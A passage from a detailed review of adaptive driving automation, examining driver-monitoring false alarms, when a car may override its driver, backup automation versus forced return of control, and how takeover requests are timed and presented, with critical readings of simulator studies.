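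Several signs of mental effort fell during the memory task, which was expected to raise them. Drivers had about three fewer bursts of sweating than when they had nothing to do, and they rated the task as less demanding than having none. In some conditions, activity at the front of the brain was lower too. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the task to watch the road. Either way, a trigger based on strong bodily responses as a sign of distraction would have picked out the wrong drivers.

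The pedestrian always came earlier in the session than the crash, so practice may explain some of the difference between the two hazards. Azimi and colleagues conclude that stable driving does not reveal a driver's internal state, and they recommend combining several kinds of sensor. Combining sensors will help only if researchers first establish what each signal means during automated driving. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) says that reliable real-time estimation of the driver's state must come before adaptive cars.

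### Why half the triggers can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of distracted moments and wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones, which is better than many of the systems that Wu and colleagues reviewed. If drivers are distracted 5% of the time, then in 1,000 checks the driver is distracted in 50 and attentive in 950. The monitor correctly flags 47.5 of the 50 and wrongly flags 47.5 of the 950, so half of its triggers are false.

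| Time distracted | False-alarm rate | Correct triggers per 1,000 checks | False triggers per 1,000 checks | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |

The same monitor's interventions are most often mistaken with the most careful drivers. For someone distracted 1% of the time, five out of six would be mistakes.

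False triggers also add handovers. If the car checks once a minute, it will trigger about 5.7 times an hour. Each time, control goes to the car and later back to the driver, so there are about 11 handovers an hour, half of them unnecessary. A car with ordinary conditional automation might need only two on the same motorway trip, one at each end. To justify the extra handovers, adaptive automation has to make each handover much safer or prevent a lot of harm between them.

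If the errors were independent, a monitor that required two positive checks in a row would still catch 90% of distracted periods, and only 5% of its triggers would be false. But a driver's glasses or low sun can cause the same error at every check.

Drivers who have seen several false triggers have good reason to ignore the next one or to turn the system off. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false triggers, but it will then miss more real lapses, and people who trust a warning system respond badly when it misses something. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested this with twenty students in a driving simulator. Each student's car followed another in slow traffic, and an alert told the student to brake whenever the car ahead slowed too sharply for the automation to handle.

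| Situation | Mean time to brake |
|---|---|
| Before the alerts were available | 1.62 s |
| After a run of correct alerts | 1.29 s |
| First time the alert failed to sound | 2.63 s |

When the alert failed, the students braked a second later than they had before using alerts. Half of them then immediately faced a second failure and responded in 1.73 seconds, so the first had made them more watchful. But their ratings of the alerts soon recovered, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that one failure would not keep drivers vigilant for long. A driver could come to rely on an attention monitor in the same way, taking the lack of a warning as proof that they are watching well enough.

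### When may a car overrule its driver?

Many researchers hold that a human must have final authority over automation. The driver is usually responsible for what happens, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a car they cannot control. The driver may also notice something the sensors have missed, such as a rubbish bag in the road. If the driver swerves to avoid it and the car blocks the swerve because of traffic in the next lane, the car could cause a crash.

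Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this principle should have exceptions. They consider a driver who fails to brake when the car in front slows sharply, and one who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. In each case, the driver's own car could give a warning or act by itself.

For braking, they compare the two options with a simple probability model. Let D be the probability that the car recognises a real danger, N the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and R the probability that the driver responds effectively to a warning. Then:

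- A warning prevents the accident with probability D × N × R.
- Automatic braking prevents it with probability D × N.

If D is 0.95, N is 0.99 and R is 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Braking is always at least as good at preventing the accident because it does not depend on the driver's response. However, the car is equally likely to misjudge a safe situation under either option, and unnecessary hard braking could cause the car behind to run into it, whereas an unnecessary warning is only annoying. The car can reduce such errors by waiting for more evidence, but the delay is a bigger problem for a warning system because it leaves the driver less time to respond.

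For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but lets the driver overcome it with extra force, from hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Soft protection lets the driver make the final decision, so a driver avoiding a rubbish bag can still swerve, but a driver who is mistaken can swerve too. Inagaki and Itoh report that both kinds appreciably improved safety in preliminary simulator experiments, but participants did not always welcome the intervention when they did not understand its purpose.

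The case against human final authority is strongest when time is short. Inagaki analysed an engine-failure alert during take-off, when the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue. He proved that, under his assumptions, the pilot should decide if the alert comes well before the plane is too fast to stop safely, even though the pilot may be slow or wrong. The automation should decide if the alert comes too late for anyone to start braking before then. In a flight-simulator experiment, some participants with full authority overran the runway, even when a display showed whether to continue or abort, but none did when the computer could take over.

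Drivers have less time to react than pilots and far less training. An airliner's collision-avoidance system typically warns the crew 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, while a car may give only a few seconds' warning. Even trained pilots can make the wrong choice. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its system's instruction to descend and the other descended despite an instruction to climb. The systems could advise the crews but could not fly the aircraft.

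Inagaki also used a computer simulation to compare three designs for emergency braking: an alert alone, an alert followed by braking if the driver did not respond, and an alert with immediate braking. The alert alone resulted in significantly more accidents. The simulation assumed that drivers become less vigilant after a long run of smooth driving, so it shows what overtrust could lead to but doesn't measure how common it is. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (2011), he again argued that a car sometimes needs to take authority from its driver.

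These arguments are convincing for brief emergency actions such as braking, where a late response could be fatal and the car can detect the danger reliably. But they do not justify giving control to a driver who has not asked for it. Inagaki describes five ways a lane-keeping system might return the steering to an inactive driver. They come from a ten-point scale of how much a computer decides for itself, which is separate from the SAE levels.

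| Step | Message to the driver | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "You seem to be bored." | The car keeps steering |
| 5 | "Shall I let you drive yourself?" | The car keeps steering |
| 6 | "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." | The car stops steering |
| 7 | "I have just handed over control to you." | The car has already stopped steering |
| 8 or higher | None | The car has already stopped steering |

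The first two messages achieve nothing if the driver is too drowsy to notice them. From step 6 upwards, the car can hand control to an inattentive driver without their agreement. At step 8, the driver may watch the car approach the edge of the lane and expect it to correct itself. If the car stops steering without the driver's consent, there may be nobody in control of the wheel, whereas a car that brakes without consent still has a working system controlling the brakes.

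## Should control go back to an inattentive driver or be taken from one?

Adaptive automation can respond to an inattentive driver in two opposite ways. In forced return, the car drives until the driver stops watching the road, then gives control back. With backup automation, the driver drives and the car takes over during lapses in attention. Simulator experiments favour backup automation for lane keeping, because forced return leaves the steering to someone who is looking elsewhere. They have not shown that backup automation prevents crashes. In one experiment, drivers with backup automation had 45 collisions with obstacles, while drivers without automation had none.

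Both designs wait for a lapse, whereas a car that follows a schedule returns control whether or not the driver's attention has slipped.

### Manual driving on a schedule

The best evidence for scheduled returns comes from a flight simulation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines. The participants also had to notice when the routine failed. Halfway through the second session, some of them monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the routine resumed. In one group everyone did this, and in another only the people who had been poor at noticing failures did.

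Before the ten minutes of manual work, every group had noticed few of the failures. Afterward, the two groups that did it noticed significantly more, whether the work was scheduled in advance or triggered by performance. The success of the fixed schedule is encouraging for carmakers because a timer needs no camera and carries no risk of misreading the driver.

However, watching gauges is an easy task to resume. A participant who was slow to resume it missed a few faults at worst, whereas a driver who is slow to resume steering may leave the lane. Every scheduled return of control in a car is also a handover, which can bring delays and rough steering.

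Drivers have another reason to want a break from automation, because it makes them sleepy. In the experiment reported in *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, most participants reported high drowsiness within 15 minutes in the automated car, and they then kept to their lane less well when they had to take over.

Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*, tested whether a period of manual driving prevents drowsiness. In a simulator, 115 people aged 20 to 70 used an automated car for 31 minutes, until a takeover request warned of an imminent collision. Some participants drove manually for ten minutes partway through, then had ten more minutes of automation before the request. The researchers measured drowsiness from the participants' own ratings and from how long their eyes closed in each blink.

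By the time of the takeover request, the period of manual driving no longer had a significant effect on drowsiness. It made no significant difference to how younger drivers took over. Older drivers who had driven manually steered and braked later than those who had not, and Wu and colleagues recommend avoiding unnecessary switches for older people.

If the benefit of ten minutes of manual driving is gone ten minutes later, the car would have to return control so often that the driver would do at least half of the driving. Few people would pay for automation like that. Shorter periods of manual driving might work equally well, and the benefit may have lasted five or eight minutes, but the experiment measured the effect of manual driving on takeovers at only one delay.

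Pan, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, view scheduled manual driving more favourably. From a review of 29 studies, they list it among the measures that keep drivers alert and help them resume steering sooner. The two conclusions are compatible if the benefit is real but brief. Pan and colleagues also found that younger drivers get drowsy more easily while older ones take over less well, so a single schedule would probably suit neither group. They note a lack of tests on real roads.

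A car could also return control only when there is something for the driver to do, such as overtaking. *The Effect of Varying Levels of Vehicle Automation* (Madigan, 2018) compared drivers who had to take control back to pass a slow vehicle with drivers who moved the indicator lever and let the car do it. Those who took control back began to overtake slightly later. They had an obvious reason to take over and could see it coming, but they still held their lane and speed less steadily and moved sideways more sharply than in ordinary manual driving. Drivers generally preferred to let the car overtake.

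### A timer or the driver's eyes?

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared returning control on a schedule with returning it when the driver looked away, using a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each driver covered 88 km of three-lane motorway three times, with the automation set to 70 mph (113 km/h). On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. The driver then had control for at least a minute, and the automation came back on once the car was moving steadily near the middle of its lane. On the remaining drive, the automation stayed on until a lane closure near the end.

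The participants were experienced drivers who had used the simulator's automation in earlier studies. Merat and colleagues report results for 37 of them, but they also say that 46 people took part and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34. To keep the comparison fair, they analysed only the first return of control on each drive.

| Manual driving after the first return | After six minutes | After looking away for 10 s |
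|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 118 km/h | 113 km/h |
| Lowest speed | 106 km/h | 96 km/h |
| Variation in lane position | 0.27 m | 0.51 m* |
| Gaze on the road centre | 73% | 72%* |

*Not significantly different from the six-minute return.

Averages over the whole manual period don't show how drivers recovered, so Merat and colleagues also divided the first minute into five-second intervals. For about ten seconds after either kind of return, drivers hardly corrected the steering. They then made a burst of corrections for 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time the car covers more than a kilometre at 113 km/h.

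The two kinds of return differed more clearly in where drivers looked. When control came back after six minutes, drivers' gaze was fairly steady from the start. When it came back because they had looked away, they needed 15 to 20 seconds to bring their attention back to the road ahead, and their gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers steer more steadily when the return of control is predictable. Their gaze data support this conclusion better than their steering data. Drivers weaved less after the six-minute return, but not significantly. They did make significantly more small, rapid steering corrections, which Merat and colleagues take as a sign of more deliberate control. Researchers usually associate such corrections with demanding driving, so the drivers may instead have been working harder. Judging by the reported statistics, this comparison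 used data from only 24 drivers.

Predictability may not be the whole explanation either. When control first returned to them, drivers had not yet been through a six-minute cycle on that drive, so the switch may have surprised them unless the practice session or the instructions had prepared them. A simpler difference between the rules is that a timer sometimes returns control to a driver who is watching the road, while a rule based on looking away always returns it to one who is not.

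The gaze rule changed drivers' behaviour during the drive. By the third time the automation switched off, about half of them had learned to keep it on by holding their head and eyes towards the road centre. Only one was inattentive enough to lose it the maximum of nine times. In that sense, the rule achieved what Merat and colleagues had wanted, a system that would support only attentive drivers.

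These drivers learned to satisfy an eye tracker. In the Volvo experiments, a gaze fixed on the centre of the road was one predictor of a crash, so a car that rewards staring ahead could encourage the wrong habit. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot and found that the drivers also learned the sequence of attention reminders and used the gaps between them for other activities.

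A six-minute timer avoids that problem but makes driving tiresome. With six minutes of automation and one of manual driving, a driver gets control back eight or nine times an hour. If the steering takes 35 to 40 seconds to settle each time, it is unsettled for at least five minutes of every hour. Merat and colleagues themselves did not think regular switching was a practical way to keep drivers in the loop.

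Talking to the driver is another way to renew attention, and it leaves the automation on. North Carolina State University's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes two experiments in which drivers heard questions about the driving, everyday conversation or nothing. When drivers chose how much of a side task to do, answering the driving questions improved their monitoring and takeovers. When the experimenters paid them to solve hard anagrams, the questions had little effect. Prompts may therefore help a bored driver, but they probably aren't enough for one absorbed in something else.

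### Backup automation against forced return

Carmakers already use a form of forced return. Many cars switch the automation off when a supervising driver ignores warnings to pay attention. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, asked whether it would be better to take control from an inattentive driver instead.

The 31 participants, mostly young men, sat at a desk with a monitor, a gaming wheel and an eye tracker. They steered along an empty road while the computer held the speed at 70 km/h. Each drive lasted almost six minutes, and six times during it they heard a beep and had to change the disc in a CD player beside the wheel. They had to keep their left hand on the wheel and look at what their right hand was doing.

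Everyone drove once manually, once with backup automation and once with forced return. With backup automation, the car started steering after the driver had looked away from the monitor for 1.5 seconds, and returned control once the driver had looked at the monitor for 4.5 seconds in total. Under forced return, the car normally steered, but it stopped after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds and started again once the driver had watched the road for 4.5 seconds.

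| Median result | Manual | Backup automation | Forced return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the car was steering (overall) | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average lane error, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average lane error while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest lane error | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 47% | 32% | 47% |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

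Lane error is the distance between the car and the middle of its lane. Forced return had the lowest overall average lane error because the car steered itself for 76% of the drive with almost no error. Drivers steered for the other 24% and were typically 0.71 metres off centre. Those short periods account for 0.17 metres (0.71 × 0.24) of the overall average, which is nearly all of it.

The largest error is a better guide to safety, because a car that leaves its lane even once can hit something. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 2.5 metres off centre has its middle on the line. Under forced return, the typical driver went well past that point. With backup automation, a car two metres wide would have put its wheels only slightly over the line.

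The errors made while the driver was steering exaggerate the difference between the designs. People steered mainly when they were busy with the CD player under forced return, but mainly when they were not busy with it under backup automation. The manual drive included both situations. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that backup drivers also benefited from getting the car back in the centre of its lane, or from feeling more at ease. Even without either benefit, their errors would have been lower, because the car did most of the steering while they were busy.

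Faults in the equipment added to the problems of forced return. The wheel on the desk was disconnected from the simulated car while the automation was steering, so when control returned to the driver, the car's steering jumped to the wheel's current angle. The same thing happened with backup automation, but by then the driver had been watching the road for several seconds and had seen a warning light for 1.4 seconds. Under forced return, the light came on only 0.75 seconds before the switch, on a dashboard the driver was not looking at. Looking away for a third of a second also restarted the 4.5-second count under forced return, whereas with backup automation the driver had to look away for 1.5 seconds to restart it. This unintended difference made it harder for a distracted driver to get the automation back.

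A better wheel and an earlier warning would therefore help forced return, but it would keep its basic weakness of starting a handover when the driver is least able to complete one. The workload ratings fit this explanation. Backup automation took over the steering just as the driver got busy, while forced return added steering to a task that already occupied the driver's eyes and right hand.

The evidence that backup automation led to a smaller largest error than either alternative is fairly strong for a small experiment. It is less clear that forced return was worse than ordinary driving on that measure, because the difference did not meet Cabrall and colleagues' strict standard of significance. The experiment also could not fairly test whether forced return deters people from looking away, because the beep required them to do so. Merat's drivers could choose where to look, and many learned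 to keep their eyes on the road.

### Why drivers with a backup hit obstacles

The empty road had none of the situations in which a driver most needs help. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) added two obstacles and compared backup automation with supervised automation. They recruited 91 students and analysed the results of 89. Each student drove once on a desktop simulator, for under three minutes, while doing a memory task that involved repeating the last number shown on a laptop to one side.

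There were seven conditions, with 12 or 13 students in each:

- conventional driving without automation
- supervised automation with hands off the wheel
- supervised automation with one hand on the wheel
- four versions of backup automation, which combined two triggers with either a visible or a hidden status display.

The simpler trigger switched the automation on when the driver had looked away for too long. The other also required that the car be about to leave the road or hit something. In *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, the doctoral thesis that both experiments belong to, Cabrall (2019) argues that a driver's attention should be judged against the demands of the situation, much as the theory of Minimum Required Attention does.

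After about a minute, a fallen tree appeared roughly five seconds ahead. A minute later, a stalled motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead. The researchers had programmed the automation to fail silently by driving through both without warning.

Under supervised automation, drivers did not respond to 16 of the 52 obstacles they met (31%). Ten of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who had a hand on it. Only 2 in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle that came later, probably because they expected trouble after the tree. On real roads, drivers would seldom meet two such failures within a minute.

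With backup automation, the experimenters judged that drivers had ignored or not noticed only 3 of 102 obstacles (3%). Yet these drivers crashed often.

| | Car in control | Obstacles met | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional driving | 0% of the time | 24 | 0 |
| Backup triggered by gaze | 56% of the time | 52 | 12 (23%) |
| Backup triggered by gaze and danger | 17% of the time | 50 | 33 (66%) |

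Cabrall and colleagues traced most of the 45 collisions to the system. In 19 of them, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Software faults caused another 18. In one such fault, for example, the car kept control even though it had classified the driver as attentive. In 5 cases, nobody had recorded whether the driver was aware of the obstacle, and in the remaining 3 the driver was not trying to avoid it.

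A programming error doubled all the time limits in every backup condition. The team had halved the eye tracker's frame rate to cope with a lag but had not adjusted the software that counted frames. The car therefore took over after the driver had looked away for 3 seconds instead of 1.5, and gave control back after the driver had watched the road for 4 seconds instead of 2. A driver who looked up the moment the tree appeared would have got the steering back with one second left. For the motorcycle, which appeared with 2 seconds' notice, even the intended 2-second limit would have left no time.

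That part of the problem came from the design, which returned control only once the driver had looked at the road for long enough or the danger had passed. A backup needs to yield as soon as an alert driver turns the wheel, or a driver who has seen an obstacle will be unable to steer around it.

The trigger that took account of danger did worst. At the fallen tree, 20 of the 25 drivers with this trigger crashed, and in 17 of those crashes the car was in control on impact. The car had probably taken over because there was something ahead, and then held the middle of the lane, where the tree was. These collisions suggest that the trigger made driving less safe, although Cabrall and colleagues conclude, from how long the cars spent off the road and how safe drivers felt, that it reduced unnecessary interventions without harming safety. Some of the difference in collisions may come from speed,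 since the simpler trigger slowed the car so often that it averaged about 47 km/h, compared with 60 km/h with the trigger that took account of danger.

Because of these faults, the collisions do not fairly test a well-made backup, and it is hard to claim that backup automation is safer than supervision. The researchers measured the 31% and 3% differently. For supervised automation, they checked the recordings for any steering or braking, while for backup automation they relied on an experimenter's impression of drivers who had crashed. Even if all five unrecorded drivers had missed the obstacle, the backup figure would rise only to 8%, so the gap is probably real. But the gap is in how many drivers reacted, and many who reacted still crashed. Since the automation would have driven into anything the driver ignored, the 16 failures to respond suggest a collision rate of at least 31% under supervision,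 compared with 44% with backup automation.

The evidence for an effect on attention is stronger. The monitor classified supervising drivers as distracted for 75% of the drive, compared with 54% for drivers with a backup and 53% for conventional drivers. Everyone had the same laptop task, so keeping people driving seems to have kept them about as attentive as ordinary drivers. The evidence for a benefit to lane keeping is weaker. Drivers with a backup spent 4% of the time partly off the road, compared with 7% for conventional drivers. Cabrall and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but by their own figures the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

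Together, the two experiments give good reason to let the car hold the lane when the driver is distracted, and not to hand the steering to someone who is looking away. Neither tested a backup that could both detect an obstacle and give up control when the driver steered. Such a system would be closer to what a carmaker might sell, and it could do much better than the simulated one.

### Will drivers lean on a backup?

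A backup can encourage the lapses in attention it is meant to cover. In the 2018 experiment, drivers were more likely to keep their eyes on the CD player with backup automation than when driving manually, and they scored slightly better at changing the disc (9.0 out of 10, against 8.5). When driving manually, they kept glancing up to stay in their lane. Cabrall and colleagues point out that the 22 of 31 drivers who preferred the backup may have done so partly because it let them do something else. In 2020, drivers with a backup were no more distracted than conventional drivers, but they had under three minutes to learn how inattentive they could be, and half of them did not know the backup was there.

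How much it matters that drivers look away more often depends on how good the backup is. Suppose drivers look away k times as often once they have a backup, and it safely handles a share c of the dangerous lapses. The remaining risk is k × (1 − c) times what it was before, so the backup makes driving safer only if c is greater than 1 − 1/k. If drivers look away 20% more often, the backup has to handle more than 17% of the lapses, and if they look away twice as often, it has to handle more than half. Cabrall and colleagues cite a review in which people completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen under highly automated driving as in manual driving, which gives a rough indication of how far behaviour can shift. A backup that affected people that strongly would have to handle 62% of dangerous lapses just to keep the risk from rising.

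Cabrall's team tried two ways of limiting this. The first was to make the backup unpleasant. Whenever it took over, it gradually slowed the car, so drivers who looked away made less progress. With the simpler trigger, this happened so often that drivers rated their satisfaction with the system at an average of 3.9 out of 10, compared with 6.3 among drivers whose backup took over only when there was danger. A penalty may discourage people from looking away, but it may also lead them to switch the system off.

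The second was to hide the backup. Drivers with a hidden backup believed they were driving an ordinary car and saw no message when the automation took over. People can hardly rely on something they do not know about, and most drivers never notice electronic stability control at work. A distracted driver will not see a status display, and in the 2018 experiment three people complained that the status bar was annoying, useless or in the way.

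Hiding the status made no significant difference to distraction, lane keeping or scores on the laptop task. Collisions were about as common with a hidden backup (22 of 52 obstacles) as with a visible one (23 of 50), but there were too few people and the drives were too short to show that the two are equivalent. Any benefit from hiding the backup would also be hard to preserve in privately owned cars, because the manual would have to describe the system and most owners would notice within a few months that the car tends to straighten itself out when they look at a phone.

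Concealment also suits some interventions better than others. Stability control makes brief corrections and leaves the driver in charge of the steering. But if a hidden backup takes over the steering completely for several seconds, a driver who looks up and swerves will find that the wheel does nothing and won't know why. In 2018, Cabrall and colleagues had suggested hiding the automation only where it acts unobtrusively, through small corrections or by blending its steering with the driver's.

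### Later designs

The closest later studies have developed related designs instead of repeating the comparison between backup automation and forced return. Neither Cabrall experiment addressed what the car should do if the driver never looks back at the road. *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, by Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, describes a system for drivers who have to keep their hands on the wheel while supervising. It is meant to identify a drowsy driver, keep the car in its lane and finally stop it, so that control doesn't have to return to someone who may be asleep.

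Other researchers have looked for a backup that does not have to take control away from the driver. Cabrall and colleagues cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which steering support that acted only when needed avoided the complacency that followed continuous support. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* that earlier studies found that guiding forces on the wheel help distracted drivers. Their system adjusts the force to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles, and they tested it on 18 people making lane changes with and without a distraction. Because driver and car steer together, a driver who sees an obstacle can turn the wheel without waiting for an eye tracker.

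Researchers have not yet agreed on a rule for when automation should take over from an inattentive driver and when it should prompt the driver to re-engage. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* described this choice in 2025 as a key challenge for adaptive automation. As in Inagaki's emergencies, the answer may depend on whether the driver has time to respond to a prompt.

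## Can the handover itself be fitted to the driver?

Whatever rule decides who drives, a car can adapt how early it requests a takeover, how it presents the request and how quickly it releases the steering. The evidence is best for presentation. In simulators, drivers missed fewer requests when these appeared at eye level, and they steered sooner when a warning named a direction. Adapting the timing and the steering release is less proven, because the researchers who proposed these methods had not yet tested them on people taking over from an automated car.

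### When should the request come?

Takeover times vary too widely for one fixed time budget to suit every driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose that the car predict how long this driver will take to respond in this situation, then add a margin for the manoeuvre. They call the margin the takeover buffer:

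time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer has two parts. The safety buffer runs from the driver's first deliberate input until the evasive action ends, and the comfort buffer is the time that remains. Suppose a driver has 7 seconds, first steers after 2.5 seconds and clears the obstacle after 5.5. The takeover buffer is 4.5 seconds, made up of a 3-second safety buffer and a 1.5-second comfort buffer.

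To find out how long the buffer should be, the team had 57 people take over nine times each in a simulator. The car was travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway with a crash ahead, and the time budget was always 7 seconds. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and before each request drivers did a memory task at one of three difficulty levels. After each takeover, they moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

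Nobody crashed, but having 7 seconds to take over suited drivers much better on an empty road than in denser traffic, where they braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk. A harder memory task also made them feel more at risk and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they wanted.

Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds for the handover. Those who took over quickly typically wanted a buffer of 6.35 seconds, while those who took over more slowly wanted 5.30 seconds. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule that separates quick from slow takeovers at a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds.

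| Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s | 232 m |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s | 260 m |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 233 m |
| 5.0 s | 5.30 s | 10.30 s | 286 m |

The third row shows a flaw in the rule. A driver expected to be a tenth of a second slower gets a budget almost a second shorter. The team also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets (6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time), which would avoid this drop.

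The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. Some of that improvement probably comes from giving everyone more time, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds would have been a stronger comparison. The participants never drove with an adaptive budget, so the experiment shows what they said they wanted but not whether they would drive better with it.

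Liang and colleagues also concluded that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort. But with a budget of 7 seconds, only drivers who responded within about 2 seconds had a buffer that long. They may have been more skilled, or facing an easier situation, so a slow driver given the same buffer might not do as well. The experiment also could not test longer buffers. There is some evidence that more time eventually stops helping. In a study of two-stage warnings, J. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 7 seconds between the stages worked well, while 9 seconds led drivers to pay more attention to what they had been doing before.

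In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over before a simulated car stopped driving itself, with no hazard ahead. On average, drivers pressed the takeover button after 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds respectively, so they left most of the extra time unused. They felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the time allowed had no significant effect on where they looked, or on their speed and steering afterwards.

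Gomaa and colleagues recommend 12 seconds in visually complex surroundings and 8 in simple ones. Their results give little support for this difference, because extra time did not help significantly more in complex surroundings.

The range of a car's sensors limits how much time it can give the driver to take over before it reaches an obstacle, but a car that predicts a slow response could gain time by driving more slowly before anything goes wrong. Liang and colleagues intend their rule only for non-urgent situations.

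### How should the car present it?

A driver who is looking at a tablet may not see a visual takeover request. In a second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues showed 29 drivers a request either on a simulated head-up display, in the driver's line of sight to the road, or on a screen 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. The drivers were searching for shapes or typing city names on a separate tablet, and each request came 7 seconds before a collision.

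| | Head-up display | Screen beside the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Requests missed | 3 of 116 | 15 of 116 |
| Mean response time, when drivers responded | 2.59 s | 2.78 s |

The number of missed requests matters more than the difference of a fifth of a second in average response time. Drivers also followed a better path around the hazard after a head-up warning. The head-up display had a clear advantage in response time on the slower city roads, but the two displays did not differ significantly on faster rural roads.

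Gomaa and colleagues want the car to choose the display according to the situation and where the driver has been looking. They suggest the screen beside the wheel for hazards that need a fast response, even though drivers missed five times as many requests there. They also sorted drivers into two groups by gaze, one of which missed 14 of the 18 requests. They describe this group as spending more time on the tablet in their results, but as watching the road more in their discussion. Until someone resolves this contradiction, a car could not use gaze to pick the display, and showing every request at eye level seems the better default.

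Drivers can hear a warning wherever they are looking, and the sound can indicate where to steer. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car, with their hands on the wheel. The car was in the middle lane of a motorway at 60 mph when the screens went grey for at least four seconds. When the view returned, the automation was off, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck was blocking one of the side lanes.

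Drivers heard a single word through headphones. "Left" or "Right" played in the matching ear, and "Look" played in both. On one drive the direction meant the free lane, and on the other it meant the lane with the truck.

| | Free lane named | Truck's lane named | "Look" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steering input | 0.51 s | 0.55 s | 0.93 s |
| First input in the right direction | 94% | 95% | 86% |
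| Peak sideways acceleration | 3.6 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |

Drivers responded 0.42 seconds sooner, or about 11 metres at that speed, when the warning named the free lane instead of saying "Look". They also swerved less sharply, probably because they had started earlier. Naming the free lane led to slightly faster responses than naming the danger, and drivers found it less work. However, in earlier video experiments, Chen and colleagues found faster responses when the warning pointed to the hazard, and de Winter and colleagues found no difference.

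These response times are shorter than those in most takeover experiments partly because Arabian and colleagues measured them from when the view returned, up to 0.6 seconds after the word had started. The earlier the word came, the sooner drivers steered once they could see. Arabian and colleagues attribute this to sights dominating sounds when both arrive together, and suggest that cars play a directional sound slightly before showing the matching symbol. But the experiment delayed the view of the road, not a symbol, and hearing the word earlier would speed up the response even without this dominance.

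A bigger obstacle to using such warnings is that "Left" is ambiguous. The participants knew before each drive whether it meant the way out or the danger, and they had practised 12 times. An owner who hears the word once a year could easily steer towards the truck. "Steer left" would be clearer but takes longer to say. The car must also detect which lane is free, and if it can do that and has detected a stationary vehicle three seconds ahead, it should probably be braking already.

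When there is more time, the car can check what the driver has noticed. In *Directability, Eye-gaze, and the Usage of Visual Displays*, Clark, Stanton and Revell had drivers play Tetris in a simulated car until a planned handover. The car then asked questions aloud, such as which lane it was in or what colour the vehicle in front was, and repeated any that the driver got wrong. It normally handed over once the driver had answered more than half correctly. Drivers started with five questions and could later choose anywhere from one to ten.

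The questions directed drivers' gaze, although the analysis covers only 30 of the 65 participants, mainly because the eye tracker had trouble following the others. An answer is better evidence than a glance, since a driver who names the colour of the car ahead must have noticed it. But naming the colour doesn't show that the driver knows whether that car is about to brake. In this experiment, drivers who failed the test got an extra warning and then control of the car anyway. A production car could keep driving or stop safely instead.

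### How quickly should the car let go of the steering?

Most handovers of steering are abrupt. The automation is steering at one moment and the driver at the next, although drivers may need more than half a minute to steady their steering. The car could instead pass authority over gradually, by making the steering command a weighted sum of the two inputs:

steering command = w × driver's input + (1 − w) × car's input

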